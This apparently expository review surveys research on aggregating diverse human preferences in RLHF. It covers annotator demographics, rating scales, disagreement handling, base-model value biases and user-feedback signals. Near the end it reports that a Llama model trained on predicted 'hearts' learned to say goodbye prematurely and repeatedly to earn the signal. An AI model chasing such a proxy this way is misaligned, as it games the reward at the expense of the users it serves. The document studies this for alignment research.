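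In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about less extreme populations. They relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with the choices of three simulated groups, one preferring long conversations, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model built from Llama-3-8B agreed with the groups' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A policy trained with DPO, judged by its implicit scores, agreed on only 67.4%. The two methods have the same distortion in theory, so most of the difference must come from how they are trained in practice rather than aggregation.

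They also examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the possible responses as candidates and estimating how much each political group valued them. On 20% of the questions, changing how often each response appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and on 9% it could change the winner. The average reward doesn't depend on how often each response appears. But survey responses are a poor stand-in for chatbot answers, because someone who says she is unlikely to buy an electric car is describing herself rather than choosing a response that everyone should receive.

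### Why the average, and what it takes to learn it

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a mixed population should maximise the average of people's rewards, because comparisons never fix the zero point of anyone's reward. Suppose one person values answer A at 4 and B at 1, while another values A at 0 and B at 2. A has the higher average, but a rule based only on the worst-off person selects B. If we add 5 to both of the second person's values, her choices stay the same and A still has the higher average, but the worst-off rule now selects A.

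They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids such reversals. This rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off group unless something other than comparisons fixes the rewards' zero points, for example by measuring every answer against a refusal. The weights don't have to be equal. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weights the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might make the moral decision to give disadvantaged people more weight.

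Anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answer has the highest average, so developers need to know something about who made each choice. The least demanding option is to record which judgments came from the same person. If p is the share of people who choose the first answer and Δ is the mean gap between the rewards of the two answers, then approximately

p = σ(Δ) + ½ σ″(Δ) × (variance of the gap between people)

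where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training leaves out the last term. Pairs of judgments by the same person supply the variance.

In the even-split example, a person asked twice would choose the first answer both times in 32% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. We can tell from this that people differ, but not which answer is better, because reversing everyone's preferences also gives 32%. The correction doesn't help, since σ″ is zero at an even split. It worked better in a simulation with three groups, where DPO favoured a compromise and the corrected version moved towards answers with a higher average.

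The mean gap can be learned exactly if one representative of every group judges each pair of answers. Suppose four equally large groups have the preferences from the opening example, so that one chooses the first answer 95% of the time and the other three choose it 35% of the time. All four representatives choose the first answer in 0.95 × 0.35³ = 4.1% of cases and the second in 0.05 × 0.65³ = 1.4%. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, divided by the number of groups, equals the mean gap of 0.27. A version of the DPO loss that uses only unanimous judgments therefore learns the right policy.

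In this example it also throws away about 95% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly on such judgments and reaches the right answer has to ignore every case of disagreement. In their experiment with Llama, the unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for the policy. But they resampled the simulated judgments for each pair until all three groups agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how discarding judgments would affect the results with real annotators.

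A more practical alternative is to train one reward model per group, average their scores, relabel the comparisons using those averages, and then train as usual. This uses all the data, but it needs several models and a way to tell which group each annotator belongs to. Finding the groups may be the hardest part, since demographics are weak predictors of everyday preferences.

### Asking annotators for more

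Other methods need less knowledge about groups but make stronger assumptions about how people choose. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as helpfulness and caution, with weights that form a vector of length 1. They also assume that each person always chooses the answer with the higher utility.

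Suppose developers ask people to choose between pairs of options whose features differ in every direction equally often. For each choice, they take the direction from the rejected option's features to the chosen option's. A single choice gives little information about a person's weights, but the average direction over many different pairs points in the same direction as those weights. Averaging over different people, with one choice each, gives a multiple of the population's mean weights.

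This is compatible with the even-split example because fixing the length of the vectors assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. The method can detect that someone cares more about caution than about helpfulness, but not that she has more at stake than other people in everything the chatbot says. Developers must also produce pairs of answers that differ in any direction they choose, which is hard because language models rarely offer a traditional answer unless someone asks for variety.

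One comparison per person doesn't show how widely the weights vary, which matters for any objective that also depends on how utility is distributed. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, even when people choose inconsistently. One comparison is enough if annotators respond only when they strongly prefer one answer.

Developers could also ask annotators to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. This records people's first choices, which pooled comparisons between two answers can't reveal. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about a population's preferences if people choose according to hidden utilities that meet certain structural conditions. Annotators often see several answers already, so developers may need to do little more than keep the original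 choice instead of splitting it into pairs.

Using response times requires no extra questions. *Time will tell* (2018), an earlier economics paper, showed that they can reveal which of two options gives a mixed population more total utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference data using the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one answer or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses. The stronger her preference, the faster the evidence tends to build. When response times are ignored, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

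If an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average, the model predicts about 6 seconds for the quarter of people with a strong preference in the opening example and 9.7 seconds for the rest. People who choose the first answer take 8.0 seconds on average, and those who choose the second take 9.6. Choices still split evenly, but the shorter times for the first answer indicate that it has stronger support. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the mean difference in utility, even with one anonymous choice per person. With many candidate answers, they also assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, and distortion then falls to 1.

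This works only if everyone has the same threshold, although developers don't need to know it in advance. Otherwise, an unusually careful annotator would seem to care less than she does. Chatbot answers pose another problem, because much of the recorded time would be reading time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but their test on real data used much simpler choices, between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared estimates from up to 5,000 anonymous choices with the average preferences of the 98 participants, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. Adding response times raised the match from about 0.993 to 0.998, so choices alone had already come very close. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so no one can run the same test on them.

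## Which design choices change the weights?

Everything so far has started from a finished set of comparisons. But developers decide what to ask annotators, which responses to allow, which judgments to keep and which base model to train. Two developers who hired the same annotators could therefore end up with quite different weights.

### Instructions that rank values in advance

An annotator asked which of the two painkiller answers is more harmless will probably pick the referral, but the same person asked which is more helpful will probably pick the number of tablets. Actual instructions differ this much. One labelling prompt in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reads "choose the most harmless response", while one in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) makes helpfulness and honesty the most important part of the task. Both prompts are for AI models that judge in place of people, but human annotators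 get written instructions too.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the annotation guideline for an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers, which drew on more than 6,400 annotators. The guideline ranks overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language should usually make no difference, so an annotator who cares more about brevity than clarity is supposed to set that preference aside. Caution is not among the qualities that annotators rate, and an "unwarranted refusal" counts as a fault in correctness, though annotators still have to judge when a refusal is unwarranted.

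The guideline also required annotators to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, as well as requests for unsafe content, whatever the user's intent. They would have skipped the painkiller question. Helpfulness and caution conflict most sharply on requests like these, so the dataset contains little direct evidence about how to weigh the two.

When instructions are vague, annotators may interpret words like "helpful" differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends asking about narrower qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. This should make the labels more consistent, but it also moves decisions from the annotators to whoever writes the guideline.

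Even a precise guideline doesn't determine the learned weights, because the reward model is trained only on which answer won. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examines rewards built from the criteria in a written rubric, so that developers can see and change how much each criterion contributes. Developers could also prevent the fitting procedure from giving any criterion a negative weight. In the earlier example with answers D to G, this would set the weight on caution to zero, and E would rank above D, as every annotator wanted.

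### One set of ratings, many models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested several design choices on the same ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the online research platform Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which gave 27,375 ratings.

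All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people rating at random would differ 96% of the time.

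Ratings differed systematically between some groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating and 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of otherwise similar men did. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness and 58% higher odds for sensitivity. Conservatives had 27% and 28% higher odds than liberals on the same two ratings. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher helpfulness rating.

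Ratings from Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 differences, and seven were significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four that chance alone would produce. Several of the seven had p-values far below 0.05, but the weaker ones, such as the difference between political groups on emotional awareness, are more likely to be due to chance.

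The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. The groups being compared supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Training on women's toxicity ratings produced scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. None of these choices significantly affected the quality that the ratings did not cover.

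The differences in ratings don't fully explain the differences between models. DPO uses only which of two answers was rated higher, so if conservatives had rated every answer one point higher than liberals, the training pairs would have been the same. The groups must also have ranked the answers differently, unless the models differ by chance.

Raters also disagreed within each group, so no group gave the model one shared view. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The "more emotionally aware" result relies on scores from GPT-4o-mini. These scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers, but GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may simply be closer to that of liberals. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but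 it doesn't reliably show which group's ratings make a better one.

### The rating scale

To test the effect of the rating scale, Ali and colleagues converted the five-point toxicity ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and to two, dropping the neutral ratings in the two-point version. Compared with the untrained models, training lowered toxicity by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two.

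A likely reason is that coarser scales create ties. If one answer gets "agree" for toxicity and another gets "strongly agree", the five-point scale shows which is worse, while the other two scales give both answers the same rating. The researchers converted existing ratings, so their result measures the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. People who see only two options may use them differently from people who see five.

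A scale can also record preferences that annotators don't have. The HelpSteer3 scale runs from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other and has no option for a tie, although annotators can reject both answers. Under the guideline, annotators who consider the answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so three annotators who see no difference between two good answers would all record a slight preference for the shorter one. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to value brevity, even though the annotators considered the answers equally good.

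Annotators may use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators managed by one company, Scale AI, mostly gave firm preferences, while those managed by another, Translated, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, but Translated's annotators also judged different prompts, which may have been easier. If a developer gave firm preferences more influence in training, Scale AI's annotators would count for more, whether or not they cared more.

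### What happens to disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling raters who disagree about an answer's toxicity:

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings or labels left, approximately | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
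| Keep only answers with full agreement | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. The difference was 0.084, compared with 0.044 between the five-point and binary scales and 0.035 between women's and men's ratings. For toxicity, how developers processed the ratings therefore mattered more than whether women or men supplied them.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that developers should preserve, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Averaging also removes disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, yet it did almost as well as keeping everything. In both of these successful methods, every rating affects the result. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one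 rater's judgment. Requiring full agreement probably did poorly largely because so little data remained.

Lower toxicity is also a questionable measure of how well a method represents people. If some raters thought a blunt answer was acceptable, a model that reflected their views might score worse on toxicity, while a model that gave bland replies to everything could score very well without representing anyone.

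Developers sometimes remove disagreement more thoroughly than a majority vote does. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed most closely. If even those three were far apart, they dropped the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second answer. The procedure discards the −2 and the −3, which is the strongest preference of the five, and rounds the average of the rest to 2, meaning that the second answer is better. The average of all five judgments is zero.

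Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 (weighted Cohen's kappa), which they attribute partly to this filtering. The figure is useful for judging how consistent the final labels are, but it greatly overstates how much the original annotators agreed.

### Mixing datasets

Developers often combine comparisons collected under different instructions, and the proportions help set the weights. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the response that gives the number of tablets when asked which is more helpful, but only 20% prefer it when asked which is more harmless. If 80% of the comparisons come from the helpfulness question, annotators choose that response 76% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it 1.15 higher than the alternative. If only 20% do, they choose it 34% of the time and the model scores it 0.66 lower, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed. The two responses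 score equally when about 43% of the comparisons concern helpfulness, but a developer might choose the proportions only because one dataset was larger.

Adding a second goal can also reduce progress on the first without clearly improving the second. When Ali and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs for both toxicity and emotional awareness, toxicity fell by 0.16, compared with 0.24 when they used the toxicity pairs alone. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084, which was not distinguishable from the 0.068 gain from training on the toxicity pairs alone.

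Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated how datasets shift the trade-off between honesty and kindness. They gave models scenes from a psychology experiment, such as one in which a friend asks about a cake that the speaker privately gives one star out of five. The model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers inferred the weights in

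U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, and U_soc measures how favourable an opinion the reply conveys. U_pre measures how well the reply shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This makes the implicit weights visible, at least for one narrow kind of conversation.

They trained two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, separately on two datasets. UltraFeedback consists of AI judgments that emphasise following instructions and telling the truth, while HH-RLHF consists of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For both models, training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on the social value of the reply. These differences fit the datasets' aims, which makes the inferred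 weights more credible.

### The training method

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 in the painkiller example turned a 70% preference into near certainty, so the strength of the penalty clearly matters. The evidence about the choice of algorithm is mixed. Murthy and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training a policy against a reward model, and found similar patterns for most of the weights. The exception was the balance between kindness and information that the speaker wants to project, which runs from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information). PPO brought every combination of model and dataset to about 0.7, while DPO took Qwen almost to 1. In the original experiment, the value for people told to be informative was 0.49.

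That convergence under PPO may come from the design of the comparison. Every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, regardless of the dataset. The dataset could influence those runs only through its prompts and an earlier round of training on its preferred answers, so the experiment probably understates how much the dataset matters under PPO.

Ali and colleagues found a much larger difference between DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. With the combined toxicity and emotional awareness data, DPO lowered toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO did and raised emotional awareness about three times as much. This result may depend heavily on how the researchers supplied GRPO's rewards, because GRPO needs rewards for answers the model has just written, and the participants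 had rated only a fixed set of older answers. I therefore wouldn't read it as a general ranking of the two algorithms.

### What the base model brings

A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned a great deal about what people write and value. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of that earlier learning in ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments, as a possible reply. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked forms of "love" near the top, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first.

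A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested this contrast with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (freedom, success, ability) and with communion (love, family, friendship). On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions.

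The differences were moderate. Both groups of models favoured communion over agency, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The contrast already existed before any preference training. Pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma assigned probabilities to these words in the same pattern. Christian and colleagues also used the idea behind DPO to work out what reward would turn one model into the other. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it, their score for the word is

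½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the list, and the second is the implicit reward. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Ready-made reward models can differ in their training data as well as their base model, so the researchers also trained their own with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data shrank the gap, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

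Qwen-based reward models favoured communion more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its leanings.

These leanings may last partly because the candidate answers cover a limited range. Ordinary preference data contains many comparisons of accuracy and layout, but probably few that trade freedom off against love, so training may leave the weights on freedom and love close to where they started.

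Murthy and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained policies. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, regardless of the dataset or algorithm. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted both models but didn't make them converge. The study covered only two base models and two datasets, so it can't establish how much each matters in general.

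The base model can affect the final policy through both the reference policy and the reward model. Suppose the reference policy produces "freedom" twice as often as "love", and a reward model built from the same base scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the reward difference multiplies the odds by 2.7, raising them from 2 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1. A stronger penalty would reduce the reward model's influence but keep the policy closer to the reference policy, which also favors "freedom".

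### From single words to full answers

Ranking every possible word gives results that don't depend on which answers a researcher samples, so it can reveal weights that nobody would think to look for. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 200th of some 7,500 items among the volunteers but about 6,600th on average among the reward models. The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of harmlessness training, in which words for minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected answers. The volunteers may not represent the public, but it is hard to believe that any developer intended such a low score.

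A word's rank is an uncertain guide to how a reward model scores a full answer. A model that ranks "freedom" above "love" may not favour independence when someone asks about caring for an elderly parent, because the score also depends on the question, the reasons given and the tone. Single words are unusual inputs for a reward model trained on whole replies. One of the ten models ranked "Sports bra" first among the EloEverything items as the greatest thing ever, and "impossible" scored well as both the greatest and the worst thing. More common words tended to score higher, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

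Searches for high-scoring replies of several words produced some of the same themes, such as love and the view that the question is subjective. But many of these replies were ungrammatical strings with stray symbols and emojis, which a trained policy would rarely write. Murthy and colleagues' politeness scenes are closer to a real conversation, though the models only chose from a list of short phrases. A direct test would compare how reward models with identical training data but different base models score complete answers that balance the same two values differently.

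## Do annotators' trade-offs match those of users?

Suppose that confident people, shown the two painkiller answers, choose the one that gives the number of tablets 90% of the time, and that wary people choose it 30% of the time. If 80% of a developer's annotators are confident and 20% are wary, they choose it 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, and the reward model scores it ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 above the referral. But if only 30% of users are confident, users would choose it 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices would score it 0.08 below the referral.

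With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the annotators' data leads to a policy that practically always gives the number, while the users' data would lead to one that gives it 31% of the time. This gap arises even though every annotator was careful and the fitting procedure worked correctly.

### What reweighting can repair

If the developer knows which annotators are confident and what share of users are confident, she can correct the mismatch by multiplying the loss for each comparison by the group's share of users divided by its share of annotators. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for confident annotators and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for wary ones. The weighted share is then 48%, and training recovers the gap of −0.08. The result is noisier, because a fifth of the annotators now supply 70% of the weight. A thousand judgments reweighted this way are about as precise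 as 390 from a random sample of users.

Reweighting cannot help if the pool contains no wary people. The gap is then ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 whatever the developer does with the data. Reweighting also fails if she recorded the wrong trait. Suppose people are wary because they had a bad experience with a medicine, but she asked only for their age. If 80% of annotators in every age band are confident, matching the ages of her users leaves the confident share at 80%. This is a practical worry because age, gender and nationality seem to predict everyday preferences poorly.

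Even if she reweights by the right trait, she has to assume that wary annotators answer as wary users would. Wary people who sign up to rate chatbots may be more at ease with them than other wary people are. If wary annotators choose the number 50% of the time, the reweighted share is 62% and the gap is 0.49.

A developer can instead collect more judgments from the people whom her data represents badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spread a limited budget of human judgments when AI simulators, given a profile of each person, guess the rest. They rank each possible question to a person by roughly

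expected error of the simulator × the person's weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where U, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately the training labels already represent her. At ρ = 1 the last factor disappears. At ρ = −5, a question to someone at U = 0.7 counts 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone at 0.9. With human labels on 20% of the comparisons, and extra weight on a chosen group, the trained policies recovered 75% to 86% of the predictive accuracy lost by relying on simulators alone.

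Those policy tests used synthetic preferences, so they don't show how well the method would find real people whose preferences simulators mispredict. The method estimates a simulator's errors by comparing it with other language models. If all the models mispredict a wary person's preferences in the same way, the estimated error will be small and the method will be unlikely to select her for questioning.

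### Who annotates

Early developers did not always try to choose annotators who matched their users. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers' judgments, using a soft cut-off of 75%, and the researchers graded the candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI wrote that it was "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

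A screen like this can remove most of a group. Suppose half the test questions are easy ones on which everyone agrees with the researchers 90% of the time, and the other half resemble the painkiller question, on which the researchers prefer the number. If confident candidates agree with the researchers on 90% of this second half and wary candidates on 30%, their overall agreement rates are 90% and 60%, so most wary candidates fail. Whether this is a fault depends on the target population, which OpenAI said was its own researchers.

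Public datasets come with more information about their annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The participants include UK and US samples chosen to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but as a whole they lean white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

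Current practice at the leading laboratories is much harder to establish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. One question covers how a company pays the people behind its main sources of human-made data, where they live and what protections they have, and another covers the instructions they receive. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon all scored lower than the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

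Training data was among the subjects in the index on which companies disclosed least. Nobody outside a company can calculate the multipliers in the example above without knowing the make-up of its annotator pool. A low total score doesn't prove that a company hides its annotators, because the index also covers subjects such as water use and bug bounties. In the 2024 edition, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data, in which case they may have no pool to describe.

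### How the choice of raters changes the winner

PRISM shows what can happen when only the raters change. In late 2023 its participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by how often each beat the others.

The models' ranking depended on where the raters lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven in Africa. Chance probably explains part of this. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were nearly tied, and some regional groups can't have been much larger than that.

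Their next experiment more closely resembles a developer's decision. They drew a panel from the UK or US sample, had it choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger panels chose models that suited others better. All-male panels of 100 tended to choose models that suited the US sample as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size.

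The choices of an all-white US panel appeared to suit the whole sample better than those of a representative panel, but they suited non-white participants worse. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample came top in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared. If the four models in a turn were equally good, each would come top 25% of the time. The experiment only involved choosing between finished models, so it doesn't measure how far a learned weighting would shift with a different panel. But developers train on ratings like these, and Ali and colleagues found in experiments that models shift somewhat with the demographics of their raters.

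### Whose opinions do reward models reward?

Researchers can also start from the reward model and ask which members of the public it resembles. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models. Elle gave each one questions from Pew Research Center surveys, had it score every possible response, and converted the scores into shares:

share of response c = exp(r(c)) / Σ exp(r), summed over all responses to the question

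For ordered responses, such as "a lot", "some" and "not much", the distance between two sets of shares is the amount that has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Alignment is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to its maximum, averaged over the questions. If the scores for three responses are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A group that splits 20%, 30% and 50% is 0.88 steps away out of a possible 2, so the alignment on that question is 0.56.

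The data covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. How closely a reward model matched people depended mostly on which model was tested. In a parallel test on PRISM, where Elle used a different distance, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least closely matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

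If the models simply echoed highly educated annotators, one would expect a different pattern. The way alignment is measured may explain part of it. A reward model that scores all responses about equally will produce nearly equal shares, which look more like the answers of a divided group than those of a group whose members mostly agree. Strongly ideological groups may therefore match badly because their members mostly agree, whichever side they take. Doubling every score would also change the alignment without changing the order of the responses. The study compares reward models with the American public, so it can't show whether the annotators behind those models disagreed with the people who use chatbots.

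Elle then tried to fix the mismatch with prompts that named the group to represent. One gave a short biography, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and a third put a survey question about the trait, with its answer, before the real question. None worked dependably. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without any such prompt.

This makes sense if the training comparisons didn't describe who was judging, because the reward models wouldn't have learned to treat a sentence about the person differently from other text. Most of the measurements date from the third quarter of 2024, and some of the models were small even for that time, so newer reward models may respond better.

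### Judging a stranger's question

Annotators who matched users on every trait could still get their trade-offs wrong, because they judge other people's requests without sharing the user's purpose or living with the result. The annotator who compares the painkiller answers has no headache, doesn't know what else the user takes, and won't have to find an open pharmacy.

Suppose everyone would choose the number 40% of the time for a stranger and 80% of the time for themselves. The annotators' data would then give a gap of −0.41, while data from people choosing for themselves would give 1.39. Reweighting can't correct this difference, because the annotators already belong to the right groups but are choosing for strangers.

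An annotator may also notice that an answer flatters the user, when the user just feels understood. PRISM is closer to real use than most datasets because participants wrote their own prompts. But they wrote them for a paid study that asked for conversations about values and controversial topics, and little depended on the replies.

### Learning from users' reactions

The obvious remedy is to learn from users themselves. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* at Meta, where chatbot users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. They assume that annotators who follow guidelines don't share everyday users' priorities, but they don't measure the difference.

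They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained a Llama model on three scores at once. The helpfulness and safety scores came from annotators, and the third score was the hearts prediction. They set the weights explicitly, at 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
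|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and the model began to say goodbye too early. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

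Han and colleagues report that heart and helpfulness scores generally rose together, and they attribute the fall in helpfulness to having less training effort left for it. The fall is therefore not a good measure of how far users and annotators disagree. Hearts did conflict with safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, and the heart model gave good refusals lower scores as a result. Hearts thus reflect less weight on caution, relative to helpfulness, than the annotators' safety labels do, though users might not want that trade-off on reflection.

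Hearts also come from an unusual group of users. About 0.1% of messages receive one, so the 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. They are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If confident users gave hearts four times as often as wary ones, they would supply 63% of the hearts while making up 30% of the users. The developer would face the recruitment problem again, and would know even less about who was judging.

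### Filtering out careless votes

ChatGPT users sometimes see two replies and can choose the one they prefer. Their choices provide the same kind of data as annotators' comparisons and come from people who know what they wanted, but a hurried user can click at random.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find such users. The two replies come from models of different strength, and the chance that a user picks the stronger model's reply is

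½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is the share of choices that would go to the stronger model if everyone paid attention, and η measures a user's attention, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full attention. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user choosing at random about 25 times. An algorithm estimates η for each user, and the developer drops the users with the lowest estimates. In the main tests, dropping the bottom fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by one to six percentage points.

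The users in these tests were simulated and differed only in how often they clicked at random. Real users also differ in taste, and the formula can't separate taste from random clicking. As Cai and Li point out, someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive with μ = 1. For most of their analysis, they assume that μ is known and the same for everyone.

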